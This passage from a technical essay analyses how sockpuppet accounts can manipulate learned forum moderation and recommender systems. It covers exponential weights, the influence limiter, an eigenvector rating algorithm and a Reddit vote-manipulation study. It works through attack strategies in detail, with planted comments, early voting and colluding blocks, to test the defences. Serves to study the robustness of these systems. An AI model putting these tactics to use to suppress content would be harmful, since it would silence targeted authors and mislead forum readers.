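Christiano replied that if attackers can post unlimited spam, the worst case is already arbitrarily bad without virtual moderation. Any forum has to trade off letting spam through against blocking good comments, and when the loss is summed over comments, enough spam can make it as large as the attacker likes. Virtual moderation therefore doesn't worsen the worst case, but it does give people a new reason to post spam that is hard to detect. He called this a significant problem that could be fatal in the short term. He thought any forum would have to restrict someone with unlimited convincing fake accounts, whatever moderation system it used. His own research usually assumed that some minimum share of users was honest, but he hadn't yet analysed virtual moderation under that assumption.

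He is right about the worst case as he defined it, but that definition leaves out most of what Dai's attacker wants. On an ordinary forum, spam alone doesn't let anyone remove a particular comment. Virtual moderation has therefore made things worse for the person whose comments disappear, even if the sum of errors is unchanged.

### Labels the moderator never supplies

Every calculation so far has assumed that the moderator eventually judges every comment. The learner needs those judgments as labels to calculate each predictor's loss in the third step of exponential weights. Virtual moderation exists because the moderator can't supply them all.

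If the moderator reviews a random tenth of the comments, a weaker version of the bound still holds. The learner updates on about 1,000 labelled comments, where its regret is at most about 59. Because these comments are a random sample, the expected regret on all 10,000 is at most ten times that, or about 588. Reviewing only a tenth of the comments roughly triples the regret bound.

Labelling fewer comments also limits the attack. The moderator labels only about 100 of the 1,000 planted comments, which gives the sockpuppet-following predictor a lead of 50 instead of 500. With the learning rate reset for the shorter sequence, that lead keeps the prediction above 90% for about 12 labelled targets. Since only one target in ten gets a label, the forum wrongly hides about 120 comments before the learner stops, compared with about 380 when the moderator labelled everything. That is still enough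 for an attacker who wants to hide 20 comments. On average the moderator would label two of those 20, with a 12% chance of labelling none.

The random sample has to include hidden comments. If the moderator only reviews comments that are still visible, perhaps because readers can't report what they can't see, a wrongful hide never produces a label. The sockpuppet-following predictor then loses no credit for it, and the attacker can go on hiding comments indefinitely. The bound covers only labelled comments, so the learner could have zero regret on those while this was happening.

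Commenters on Dai's later post also disputed how many labels a forum needs. One didn't believe any solution could work without many more judgments by trusted evaluators. Christiano saw no theoretical lower limit so far. He had in mind a betting market like Buterin's, in which the moderator would step in only where bettors persistently disagreed and had staked enough money to pay for the review. Another commenter objected that this assumes enough people know about a disputed comment. The objection seems particularly strong for a comment that the forum has already hidden, since few people will have read it.

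### The dispute over threat models

The critic's main charge was that the theoretical analysis had missed attackers who post comments as well as vote and want to hide particular content. The critic linked this oversight to a habit taught in computer security, which is to work out the threat model first. At the critic's first security job interview, the interviewer asked how to find out whether a product such as the encryption program PGP was secure, and was surprised when the critic correctly gave this textbook answer.

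The critic had since come to think that this answer was wrong. Writing down everything that every possible attacker can do and might want is very hard, so a system proved secure under a threat model may still be insecure, though it is tempting to conclude from the proof that it is probably secure. A few days, or sometimes a few minutes, of thinking about how to attack the system might reveal what the proof left out.

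Another commenter defended threat models as a way of putting a security problem in context. They sketched five classes of attacker:

- amateurs looking for known weaknesses at random
- competent hackers with a specific target
- the same hackers with physical access
- people with subpoenas
- a large state's covert operations unit

A typical business might defend against the first three and not try to stop the other two. The critic answered that people usually have an intuitive idea of their attackers, and that even an informal list can make it harder to think of attacks that use capabilities not on it. The critic only wanted people to brainstorm attacks before writing a threat model, not to avoid writing one.

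That narrows the disagreement to the order of work, and the case of virtual moderation can't settle it. Christiano explained that there had been no threat model, so a written list of attackers can't have blinded him to this one. A list might even have helped, since commenters are an obvious entry for a forum. The choice of loss limited the analysis instead. Adding up errors is a sensible way to measure the damage done by someone who wants as many errors as possible, so the sum served as an unwritten threat model.

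Christiano also objected to treating his post as a failed security claim. He hadn't noticed the regret argument while writing the post and brought it up only when asked about adversaries. He had expected the idea to work eventually and suggested trying it, partly because the stakes were low and existing systems were already insecure. He could see why someone might call him inattentive to security when suggesting improvements to websites, though he wasn't yet convinced. He thought proposing an idea was a different stage from spending another five or ten hours looking for problems with it.

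This seems a fair defence of the post but a weaker one of the regret argument, which he had offered in answer to a question about a determined adversary.

### A guarantee that held while the recommendations got worse

A guarantee about an average can also hold in practice while attackers do damage that the average doesn't measure. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, studied a video recommender that limits how often people see unwanted videos. They asked what would happen if a small group coordinated its use of the "Not Interested" button.

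The recommender ranks videos for each user, and a filter removes those whose estimated risk of a "Not Interested" click exceeds a threshold. The system chooses this threshold using a calibration set, which is past data held back for this purpose, so that the average share of unwanted videos in people's recommendations stays below a chosen level α. It can replace a removed video with one that the user has already watched and not flagged.

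De Toni and colleagues proved that coordinated clicking makes this guarantee stronger for everybody else. If K of the Q users in the calibration set are attackers, the expected share of unwanted videos shown to the other users is at most

max(0, α − K/(Q + 1) × r)

where r is the average share of unwanted videos that the attackers report. The attackers use up part of the permitted average, so the system filters everyone's recommendations more strictly to stay below α.

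Honest users rarely report what they see. On Kuaishou, the Chinese video platform that supplied the data, the average reporting rate is about 0.002%. If 1% of users report a tenth of what they see, they add about 0.1 percentage points to the average, roughly fifty times the ordinary rate.

In their experiment, De Toni and colleagues used real Kuaishou interactions and turned randomly selected calibration users into attackers. They left the trained recommender unchanged and recalculated only the threshold. When 1% of users (about 40 people) attacked, recommendation quality for the others fell by up to 20%, as measured by nDCG, a standard score that gives more credit for relevant items near the top of a list. When the attackers flagged a tenth of their videos, up to 80% of recommendations were videos people had already seen.

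These worst-case figures come from attackers who flag the videos the system considers least risky. Identifying those videos requires access to risk scores hidden inside the platform. Flagging the most-liked videos requires no such access and does much less damage. When 0.2% of users flagged a tenth of their videos, nDCG fell by about 10% with the hidden-score strategy and about 2% with the most-liked strategy. The share of relevant videos in people's top 20 fell by about 60% with the hidden-score strategy and about 10% with the most-liked strategy.

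The attackers couldn't suppress a chosen category. Flagging all videos with a particular tag reduced that tag's exposure no more than flagging the same proportion of videos at random. The calibration counts how many videos in a list users flagged, not which ones, so the attackers can only make the filter stricter for everyone.

This reassuring result doesn't apply to virtual moderation, because the model there learns what particular accounts' votes mean. Learning this makes its predictions accurate, but it also lets an attacker target particular comments by casting those votes on one comment and not on another.

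As a remedy, De Toni and colleagues gave each user a separate threshold, calculated only from that user's clicks. Under the strongest attack, this raised nDCG by up to 0.3 compared with a shared threshold and cut the number of repeated videos by about 99%. They tested this only on past data with simulated attackers, and noted that delays, interface design and varied user behaviour could change the results on a live platform. They also warned that a few people who press the button often in good faith could make a shared filter stricter in the same way.

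A forum could copy the remedy by giving each reader a personal filter trained on that reader's own votes, so that a sockpuppet's votes would affect only what that account saw. But a filter would have little to learn from if its reader rarely voted, and the forum would no longer have a single trusted moderator whose decisions applied to everyone. To keep shared decisions, the forum has to limit each account's influence over them.

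## How the influence limiter makes accounts earn their weight

A forum could give every new account almost no influence and let it gain more by improving the predictions. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed an algorithm that does this for recommender systems, to defend against shilling. A year later they summarised that work and a follow-up paper in a short letter, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*.

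Resnick and Sami aimed first to bound the damage an attacker can do, and second to waste as little honest information as possible. A regret bound adds both kinds of loss into one total, but Resnick and Sami kept them separate because they thought attackers would have no incentive to attack if the damage was limited.

### Starting credit, limited influence and the update

The influence limiter works on top of whatever model turns ratings into predictions. It handles the ratings in the order they arrive and keeps a running balance for each account. On a forum with virtual moderation it would work like this:

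1. Every account starts with a balance of c/n. Here n is the number of fake accounts the forum wants to withstand, and c is the total damage it will accept from all of them together.
2. When an account votes, the model proposes a new prediction. The limiter moves the current prediction only a share β of the way there, where β is the account's balance or 1, whichever is smaller.
3. After the moderator's decision, the account's balance changes by β × (error before the vote − error at the proposed prediction). The error is the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

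Resnick and Sami limit the harm an account can do on the next item to what its earlier ratings have contributed, plus c/n. The share in step 2 keeps to that limit because squared error can rise by at most 1 on any comment, so an account with a balance of 0.001 can add at most 0.001 to the error. A lemma in the appendix to the 2007 paper also uses squared error as its loss, under the name "quadratic scoring rule".

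Suppose the forum sets c to 1 and n to 1,000, so that a new account starts with a balance of 0.001. The account votes on a comment with a predicted 50% chance of being hidden, and the model proposes 90%. The limiter moves the prediction to 50.04%. If the moderator hides the comment, the error at the proposed prediction is 0.01 instead of 0.25. The account receives a thousandth of that 0.24 improvement, and its balance rises to 0.00124.

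### A thousand fresh accounts

Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with up to n fake accounts can do at most c of immediate damage in total across all items. The limiter meets this definition under mild technical assumptions about the attack, whatever share of the raters is honest. In the example, wrongly moving a good comment's prediction from 0.1 to 0.6 raises its squared error from 0.01 to 0.36, which is 0.35 of damage. A thousand fresh sockpuppets with a joint allowance of 1 could do this at most twice.

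Duplicate accounts also gain less than they do under naive Bayes, because the limiter credits each account only for the change its own vote makes to the prediction. Once the first sockpuppet has enough influence to move the prediction for a planted comment to 90%, the next one can reduce the error only slightly, so it earns little credit.

Honest newcomers face the same restriction. While an account's balance is below 1, each labelled comment multiplies it by 1 plus the improvement in error, so its changes compound. For example, a member's votes might justify moving predictions from 50% to 70%, and the member might turn out to be right 70% of the time. The balance then grows by 16% when the member is right and shrinks by 24% when the member is wrong. On average, it takes about 320 labelled comments to get from 0.001 to 1. The lemma in Resnick and Sami's appendix guarantees that the average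 logarithm of the growth factor is at least half the expected improvement in error, which gives an upper estimate of about 345 comments here.

Until then, the forum discards useful votes. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each genuine rater, totalled over all the items they rate, is at most proportional to log(n/c). In a 2008 paper, they showed that no other algorithm can avoid a loss of that order in the worst case. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. If a thousand accounts guess on comments that the moderator is equally likely to hide or keep, about one of them will be right ten times in a row. A newcomer with ten correct votes and no other history has the same record as that lucky guesser, so a robust system can't trust either yet.

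Among a million accounts that guess, the luckiest would get about twenty right in a row. An attacker who can create any number of accounts can produce a run of any length, so a robust recommender would have to discard everything the honest raters contributed. Resnick and Sami concluded that no useful recommender can be robust against unlimited fake accounts.

### Credit earned on planted comments

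A sockpuppet that votes on planted comments knows in advance how to vote. Each time the moderator hides one, the sockpuppet's balance grows by 24%, and after 33 labelled comments it has full influence, meaning a balance of at least 1. The honest member needed about 320. A stricter setting slows both accounts in proportion. With n at a million, the sockpuppet needs 65 planted comments and the honest member about 640.

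From then on, the sockpuppet earns the full 0.24 for each planted comment it moves from 0.5 to 0.9. If the forum hides comments above 0.5, the sockpuppet can hide a good comment by moving it from 0.1 to 0.6, but it loses 0.35 once the moderator corrects the mistake. It earns 0.72 from three planted comments, more than the 0.70 it loses on two wrongful hides. The attacker can repeat this for as long as the moderator keeps hiding the planted comments.

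A higher threshold means each hide uses up more reputation, but it doesn't end the cycle. On a forum that hides comments at 90%, the sockpuppet has to move the good comment from 0.1 to 0.9, which uses up 0.80. Ten planted comments then earn enough reputation for three hides.

The exchange rate depends heavily on what the prediction was before the sockpuppet voted. In the table, the account again starts at 0.001, and a wrongful hide counts as a loss of 0.35.

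| Planted comment's prediction, before and after the vote | Credit at full influence | Planted comments to reach full influence | Planted comments per wrongful hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.9 | 0.5525 | 16 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.24 | 33 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.08 | 90 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.0075 | 925 | 47 |

The first row shows a problem for a healthy forum. If moderators hide only a quarter of comments, a sensible model starts an unrated comment at near a 25% chance of being hidden, and a vote that correctly predicts a hide then earns more than twice as much as it does from 50%. An attacker could earn enough weight from two planted comments to cause three wrongful hides.

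In the last row, honest downvotes have already brought the prediction to 0.9, so the sockpuppet adds and earns almost nothing. This protection works well only when honest members vote first, because the limiter gives credit in the order the votes arrive. An attacker who posts the planted comments knows when they will appear and can vote within seconds. Honest members who vote later then find the prediction already at 0.9 and earn only 0.0075.

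The attacker could also build up credit without planting anything, by using a script to downvote other people's obvious spam before anyone else sees it. Those downvotes would do the forum some good in the meantime.

This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds net damage. An account that correctly identifies three bad comments and misrepresents two good ones has still lowered the total error by 0.02. Resnick and Sami also argue that a rater who wants influence does best by rating honestly. The sockpuppet rates honestly on every planted comment, since its vote correctly predicts what the moderator will do.

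They chose net damage deliberately, and contrast their approach with Wagman and Conitzer's proposal for voting systems, which caps how far any one participant can change the distribution of outcomes. A fixed cap would protect a target comment better, but it would never let a reliable member gain influence, so the forum would lose more honest information.

Resnick and Sami's letter covers attackers who have a stake in particular items, such as the people who paid to have their articles rated highly on the link-sharing site Digg. It doesn't cover attackers who create items to earn credit by rating them. The open problems it lists include combining information from several recipients of recommendations and correcting for selection bias, but not this attack. The omission matters little for films, because few people would make 33 bad films to build a reputation by rating them, but it matters more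 for comments, because bad comments take almost no effort to write.

Resnick and Sami also point out that the limiter charges an account only for the immediate change its rating makes to the prediction, and ignores how that rating affects predictions after later ratings arrive. They considered this a more serious threat in recommender systems than in prediction markets, because recommenders typically use well-known algorithms and an attacker can easily work out what a rating will do. The gap matters on a forum because, under virtual moderation, votes are also training data. If sockpuppets' votes change the weight the model gives someone else's vote, any resulting error is deducted from that person's balance.

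The update in step 3 also needs a label. If the moderator reviews only a random tenth of all comments, fewer planted comments earn credit, but the moderator also catches only a tenth of the wrongful hides, so the exchange rate stays at three to two. As with exponential weights, the attacker loses nothing for wrongful hides if the moderator never reviews hidden comments.

### A guarantee for every honest group

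Christiano studied dishonest raters before he proposed virtual moderation. His *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) considers N participants who meet in pairs over T rounds. In each round the two decide whether to interact, and if both agree, each gets a payoff between −ρ and ρ. A participant can also be a passive resource such as a film or a news article. On a forum, the participants would be readers and comments, and an interaction would be one person reading one comment.

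Some unknown set H of the participants is honest, meaning that its members follow the protocol. The benchmark, OPT(H), is the payoff they would have had if they had always interacted with each other and never with anyone else. The main theorem is that the expected payoff of H is at least

OPT(H) − O(ρ∛(NT²))

where O(…) hides a constant factor. It holds for every possible H at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can use the same system. The theorem covers readers choosing among resources directly. For two people with payoffs of their own, it also needs either payments between them or equal expected payoffs. Christiano assumes verifiable identities, a way to broadcast messages and a shared source of randomness, and notes that a trusted central party would do instead. A forum's operator can fill that role.

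The algorithm keeps a table with the probability that each pair should interact, and every entry starts at 1. After each round, an online learning method suggests which groups should interact more and which less, and the algorithm adjusts the table a little. If the honest group is doing much worse than it would on its own, more contact inside the group and less with outsiders would help a lot. A learner with low regret can't repeatedly fail to make an adjustment that good, so the group's shortfall must stay small.

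A personal filter for each reader has too little data to learn from if the reader seldom votes. Christiano's algorithm lets readers with similar tastes benefit from each other's experience without anyone knowing beforehand which readers those are.

In this theory, comments are participants, so each planted comment increases N. If participants average k interactions, each dishonest participant adds at most on the order of ρk^(2/3) to the honest group's loss. Christiano also proved that no protocol can reduce this below the order of ρ√k, because honest users need that much experience to identify a dishonest participant statistically. With k at 100, and ρ and the constants set to 1, these bounds give between 10 and 22 bad readings for each planted comment.

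The total is large for any forum of ordinary size. With the same constants, if 1,000 readers each consider 100 of 1,000 comments, the bound allows a loss of about 27,000 out of 100,000 readings, equivalent to hiding 271 of the comments from everyone. Hiding a single target comment falls well within that bound. The comment author's interests don't count, since a passive resource has a payoff of zero and the theorem measures only what readers gain or lose.

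Christiano's dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), extends the approach to other learning problems. A learner makes each decision on behalf of one user, who then reports how bad the result was. Honest users report truthfully, and the others may report anything. In the simplest setting, the average extra regret per user is roughly proportional to √(km), where k is now the number of decisions per user and m is the fraction of users who are manipulative. This extra regret depends on how many users are manipulative, regardless of how much false data each one supplies.

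That last property concerns people who lie about their losses, so it doesn't give a forum the protection it needs against Dai's attack. Under virtual moderation, the moderator supplies every label and doesn't lie. The moderator is then the only user whose losses matter, and the guarantee reduces to an ordinary regret bound, which can hold even when Dai's attack succeeds.

In the 2014 paper, Christiano described his guarantees as similar to those of the influence limiter, but noted that the limiter needs a decision-maker who repeatedly gets useful feedback from the same source. He dropped that requirement in his own model and accepted a weaker bound on the damage per fake account. A forum with one moderator and a core of regular voters does have repeated feedback, so the limiter seems the better fit there. Christiano's algorithm would also be slow to run. He reports that the version in his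 dissertation solves an optimisation problem at every step, in time that grows faster than the square of the number of users.

### Ten percent of users, or of friends

In the 2016 discussion of Dai's attack, Christiano said he usually assumes either that at least some small share of all users is honest, "say 10%", or that the forum has access to an outside social network in which at least that share of honest users' friends is honest. Either assumption keeps the work per honest user modest; at 10%, he said, each person has to stamp out ten bad responses.

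In the 2014 paper, the loss per honest user is proportional to k^(2/3) divided by the honest share, so it rises as that share falls, with no cut-off at 10%. With constants of 1 and 10% of users honest, the bound on each person's loss exceeds their number of interactions, and so is uninformative, until they have had 1,000. With 50% honest, it becomes informative after 8. Christiano said that 50% or 90% would obviously be better, and that without some cost for creating accounts it wasn't clear a forum could count on even 10%.

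Friendships help because manipulators can open accounts more easily than they can befriend honest people. The dissertation replaces the fraction m with the chance that a random friendship of an honest user is with someone outside the honest group, plus a term that shrinks as people have more friends. If half of all accounts are manipulative but only 1% of honest users' friendships are with manipulative accounts, then over 100 decisions √(km) falls from about 7 to 1, ignoring the extra term. Christiano thought the most workable arrangement was to rely mainly on outside relationships, such as Facebook friendships, and to let complete outsiders join by paying a modest fee or verifying their identity.

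Christiano returned to fees at the end of the dissertation because a large enough number of malicious users could still do great damage under his bounds. He suggested charging everyone to enter and redistributing the money so that additional malicious users would not, on balance, harm honest ones. He left this as an open problem.

An honest majority isn't enough to stop Dai's attack. The three sockpuppets that defeated naive Bayes would make up less than 3% of the accounts on a forum with 100 honest members. Under the influence limiter, the attack may need only one account. A minimum honest share limits how many accounts the attacker has, but the attack depends on how many comments those accounts can post before honest members vote on them.

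Christiano's figure of ten bad responses per person is therefore more useful as a measure of attention. Suppose a single honest downvote brings a planted comment to 0.9. A sockpuppet that already has full influence and wants to hide 20 comments has to plant 934. A hundred members who each deal with ten bad comments could cover all of them. If the sockpuppet votes first, it has to plant only 30 comments.

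## The 2011 algorithm that needs one trusted rater

The influence limiter gives an account weight only after the moderator's decisions have shown that its votes help. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011) tried to find spam and abuse with hardly any moderator decisions, relying instead on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from people of unknown honesty. Their algorithm judges raters by how they agree with one another, and the forum has to vouch for only one of them.

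Without labels, Dai's attacker can't use the moderator's decisions to train the model. But raters now gain influence by agreeing with other raters, and the attacker controls how often the sockpuppets agree.

### Ratings and their mirror image

In the model, every post is either good (+1) or bad (−1), where bad means unmistakable abuse. An upvote counts as +1 and a downvote as −1, the reverse of the coding in the earlier examples. Rater i gives the correct rating with probability ψᵢ, which is the same for every post and unknown to the forum. Raters make mistakes independently of each other.

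Suppose three raters all upvote post A and downvote post B. They would cast these votes if A were good, B were bad and the raters were reliable, but also if A were bad, B were good and the raters were always wrong. Any set of votes has this ambiguity, because swapping good and bad posts and replacing every ψᵢ with 1 − ψᵢ leaves the probability of the votes unchanged. Collecting more votes therefore doesn't resolve it.

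If the forum knows that one rater is right more than half the time, it can rule out one of the two worlds. The forum doesn't need to know how accurate this rater is, and the rater doesn't need to vote on every post, but a less accurate rater has to vote on more of them. For the guarantee to hold with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 100 posts if the trusted rater is right 80% of the time, and nearly 900 if the rater is right 60% of the time.

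### What the agreement table reveals

Take two raters, count the posts on which they agree, subtract those on which they disagree, and divide by the total. If their errors are independent, the result averages

(2ψᵢ − 1)(2ψⱼ − 1)

Two raters who are each right 80% of the time score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If one of them is right only 60% of the time, they score 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If one is right only 20% of the time, they score −0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36. The full table of scores is therefore roughly a multiplication table, and the task is to recover each rater's factor, such as 0.6 for a rater who is right 80% of the time.

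The leading eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per rater, that does this approximately. A computer can find it by repetition:

1. Give every rater a random starting weight.
2. Score each post by adding the weights of its upvoters and subtracting those of its downvoters.
3. Give each rater a new weight according to how well their votes match the scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights keep the same proportions.

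Raters gain weight by agreeing with many others, and they gain more by agreeing with heavily weighted raters. A rater who is reliably wrong gets a negative weight, like Ben in the three-voter example.

At the end, some posts have positive scores and the rest negative. If the trusted rater's votes mostly match these signs, the algorithm labels the positive posts good. Otherwise it flips every sign. Ghosh and colleagues instead build their table by comparing posts, based on how many raters treated them alike. The repetition alternates between posts and raters, so both tables give the same classification.

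The algorithm also has an online version for new posts. It estimates each rater's accuracy ψ from past posts, then takes a vote in which each rater has weight ½ ln(ψ/(1 − ψ)). An accuracy of 80% gives a weight of 0.69, 95% gives 1.47, and 50% gives 0.

### The guarantee, after a correction

The error guarantee depends on "competence", defined as (2ψ − 1)², which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a rater who is always right or always wrong. With n raters, T posts and average competence κ̄, the share of misclassified posts is at most

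6√(log n × log(4/η) / (cκ̄n)) + 2/(κ̄T)

with probability 1 − η, provided n and T are large enough. Here c is a constant whose value the paper doesn't give.

The bound in the 2011 conference proceedings went to zero as posts accumulated, but Ghosh and colleagues later found a calculation error. In the corrected bound, the first term doesn't contain T, so more posts can't push the bound below a floor set by the number of raters. If c were 1, a thousand raters with 80% accuracy would give a first term of 1.74 at 95% confidence, so the bound wouldn't rule out the algorithm getting every post wrong.

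The simulations look much better. In the smaller one, 100 users each voted on up to 30% of 1,000 posts, or about 15 votes per post. In the larger one, 1,000 users each voted on up to 10% of 5,000 posts, or about 50 votes per post. Ghosh and colleagues ran each setting 100 times and reported the error rate that 90% of the runs stayed within. That rate fell to a few percent even at low average competence. In the larger simulation it reached zero at a competence of 0.3, which corresponds to raters who are right about 77% of the time. None of the simulated users colluded, so the results are evidence only about careless raters.

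For manipulators there is only the theory. An attacker who must pick a fixed accuracy does the most harm by voting at random, since the algorithm can invert the votes of someone who is always wrong. If b accounts may vote however they like, and collude, the bound on the share of errors grows by

6b / (κ̄_g n_g)

where n_g is the number of honest raters and κ̄_g their average competence. (The proceedings version lacked the 6.) The paper concludes that the algorithm tolerates a small constant fraction of colluding accounts. The fraction is very small. With honest raters at 80% accuracy, keeping the extra term below 10% allows six sockpuppets per thousand honest raters.

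Ghosh and colleagues also considered accounts that vote accurately elsewhere to gain trust and then all lie about one post, which is close to what Dai's attacker wants. For the online version, they bound the chance of misjudging that post, and each such account multiplies the bound by up to e^β, where β is the largest weight an account can have. (The printed formula has half this exponent, but the proof gives the full one.) With 100 honest votes on the post at 80% accuracy and no liars, the bound is about 1.5 in 100 million, if we ignore errors in the estimated accuracies. With weights capped at 1.47, thirteen liars raise it above 1.

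Few comments get 100 votes. The target in the earlier example had five honest upvotes, which at 80% accuracy carry a combined weight of 3.47. Three sockpuppets at the cap carry 4.42, so they outweigh the honest votes.

### Four sockpuppets against three honest raters

The attackers described so far gain trust by being accurate. Accounts that always vote together in a fixed pattern can gain weight without being accurate, because their errors aren't independent. Ghosh and colleagues allow for collusion in their bound but don't work out how such a block of accounts affects the table. The examples from here on apply their algorithm to this case, using numbers that aren't from their paper.

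Suppose three honest raters, H1 to H3, are each right on 80 of 100 posts, with independent errors. Four sockpuppets, S1 to S4, vote identically on every post, following a list that has nothing to do with quality. Each entry below is agreements minus disagreements.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 100 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H2 | 36 | 100 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
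| H3 | 36 | 36 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If all seven raters start with equal weights, one round multiplies an honest rater's weight by 172 (the sum of that row) and a sockpuppet's by 400. After five rounds each sockpuppet has 68 times the weight of an honest rater, and the ratio keeps growing. The algorithm ends up copying the sockpuppets' list, which rates half the posts correctly. The trusted rater can't fix this, because flipping a list that is half right leaves it half right.

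If two of the accounts always vote the opposite way to the other two, half of their entries with each other become −100. The algorithm then gives one pair negative weights, and the block is exactly as strong as if all four voted the same way.

Four sockpuppets would also win a simple majority vote among seven raters. Two would not, yet two are enough here, since 200 is more than 172. A majority vote would still classify about 75% of posts correctly in that case, against 50% for the algorithm. The number needed depends on how accurate the honest raters are:

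| Accuracy of the three honest raters | Strength of their block | Sockpuppets needed to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 108 | 2 |
| 80% | 172 | 2 |
| 90% | 228 | 3 |
| 100% | 300 | 4 |

In general, k identical sockpuppets dominate m honest raters of accuracy a when

k > 1 + (m − 1)(2a − 1)²

For 100 honest raters at 80%, that takes 37 sockpuppets, which sounds fairly safe.

### Planted comments and sparse votes

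The algorithm is no longer safe when people vote on only some of the posts. Suppose 100 honest members, including the trusted moderator, each vote on a random tenth of 1,000 ordinary posts. Any two members have about ten posts in common, and their agreements exceed their disagreements by 3.6 on average. The strength of the honest block is about 100 + 99 × 3.6, or 456. Four sockpuppets that vote together on 200 planted comments have a strength of 4 × 200 = 800. Twenty sockpuppets could reach the same strength with 40 comments.

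Now suppose that the moderator correctly downvotes 20 of the planted comments, and no other honest member votes on them. The moderator's votes link the sockpuppets' pattern to the honest members' votes and fix its sign, so that the pattern means "bad". When the sockpuppets vote in this pattern on a target, their votes far outweigh five honest upvotes, so the moderator's honest votes have helped to hide the target. Ordinary posts should still be scored mostly correctly, because the sockpuppets don't vote on them and the sign of a score depends only on the small weights the honest members have left. The forum therefore keeps working for everyone except the target's author.

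One problem is that the algorithm enters a missing vote as zero, which favours accounts that often vote together. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) instead divides each pair's agreements by the number of tasks both have done. But when only ten posts have votes from both members of a pair, their agreement rate is mostly noise. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) also notes that Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee requires a dense table of votes.

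### Finding the block

Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, use the multiplication table to find raters that depend on each other. If four raters err independently, the score for raters 1 and 2 times the score for raters 3 and 4 equals the score for 1 and 4 times the score for 2 and 3. With S1, S2, H1 and H2, the products are 1 × 0.36 and 0 × 0, so these four raters do not all err independently. In simulations with 20 raters, the method performed about as well as possible when the dependent group had up to six members, and got worse as the group grew beyond that.

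Kleindessner and Awasthi go further and allow almost half the raters to collude in any way they like. At least n/2 + 2 of the n raters must be independent and better than chance, so 100 honest raters could withstand 96 sockpuppets, but three could not withstand even one. They also show that once half the raters may collude, the same agreement rates can fit two mirror-image cases, one in which the first half of the raters is accurate and one in which the second half is. A larger table doesn't remove this ambiguity.

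Ma and Olshevsky tried a different repair that discards the most extreme values at each round of the calculation. They tested it against twelve other methods, including the 2011 algorithm, on 17 real datasets to which they had added corrupted raters. Theirs did best on 16. Across the methods, the most damaging raters were wrong more often than right, highly dependent on each other and centrally placed. Ma and Olshevsky warn, however, that where people choose what to rate, as on the review site Yelp, the table may be so sparse that their theorem can't rule out damage by even a few adversaries. They suggest asking users to rate some random items. The same problem can arise on a comment forum, where users also choose what to rate.

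Discounting a block can also reduce accuracy, because honest people can agree for good reasons. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested this with 13 AI agents built on five base models. Agents that shared a model tended to make the same mistakes, and standard methods that reward agreement did worse than a majority vote. Counting each group of similar agents as about one vote raised accuracy from 62% to 72% on 160 exam questions, and from 67% to 71% on 10,000 questions. But discounting helped only when the largest group was weaker than the other agents, and hurt when it was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish the two cases without labels.

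With 20 labelled questions, picking the best agent beat every method of combining answers on three of the benchmarks. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, by Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, also uses labels. It shows that a manager who personally checks a small number of items can find most of the good ones, even when the unreliable raters behave arbitrarily.

A few labels are clearly more useful than one trusted rater against a block that votes at random or incorrectly. They are much less useful against Dai's attacker, whose sockpuppets vote correctly on every planted comment the moderator checks.

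## Fake votes and false reports on working sites

On real sites, people have opened accounts in bulk, made them vote together and reported good comments to get those comments removed. Dai's attack uses all of these tactics, but its accounts also vote on comments a moderator is sure to hide, so that a model learns what their votes mean. The attack depends on this step, which is absent from all the incidents below.

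Part of the reason is probably that there were few models to train. Reddit, LessWrong and the comment systems of the 2010s mostly counted votes, so a fake vote took effect immediately. The forum software Discourse is closer to virtual moderation, because it gives more weight to people whose past reports moderators agreed with.

### Fifty accounts on Reddit

Desai, Slaviero and Meer (2014), in *Weapons of Mass Distraction*, investigated how far sockpuppets could change what people read. They worked for the security consultancy Thinkst, and Radio Free Asia funded the research, according to the magazine Vice. The researchers built up more than 50 accounts on Reddit, a site made up of many separately moderated forums called subreddits. They signed up through web proxies and solved the sign-up puzzles by hand.

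Fifty accounts could easily put a new post on the front page of r/netsec, a computer security subreddit with about 130,000 subscribers. On r/worldnews, which had more than 6 million subscribers, they were less successful at promoting posts but could still push them down. One post fell from 70 points to 30, which is about the most that 50 accounts with one vote each could do.

Downvoting worked best soon after a post appeared. Once the post's score fell below the level at which readers stop seeing it, it got few honest upvotes to raise its score again. Voting early would help an attacker under virtual moderation for the same reason.

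The researchers also tried a less noticeable method, upvoting their own post and giving competing new posts just enough downvotes to cancel those posts' early upvotes. Then they tried a very conspicuous one, in which the accounts downvoted every new post as it appeared. On r/worldnews, this led to a lot of speculation about who was responsible. The moderators of r/netsec discussed the problem and asked Reddit's staff for help, but they identified only 20 of the 50 accounts.

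Desai and colleagues thought the accounts should have been much easier to spot. The accounts voted in step, had signed up at similar times and had names that followed a pattern. Some shared an email domain, some connected through publicly listed proxies, and many had hardly taken part in anything else. Volunteer moderators can't see most of this, but the company can. An attacker could avoid most of these signs with a little care, but voting in step is harder to give up because the accounts exist to do it.

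The gap between the two subreddits is expected on a site that counts votes, because fifty fake votes matter less where thousands of people are voting. A learned model can reduce that protection, as naive Bayes did in the earlier example.

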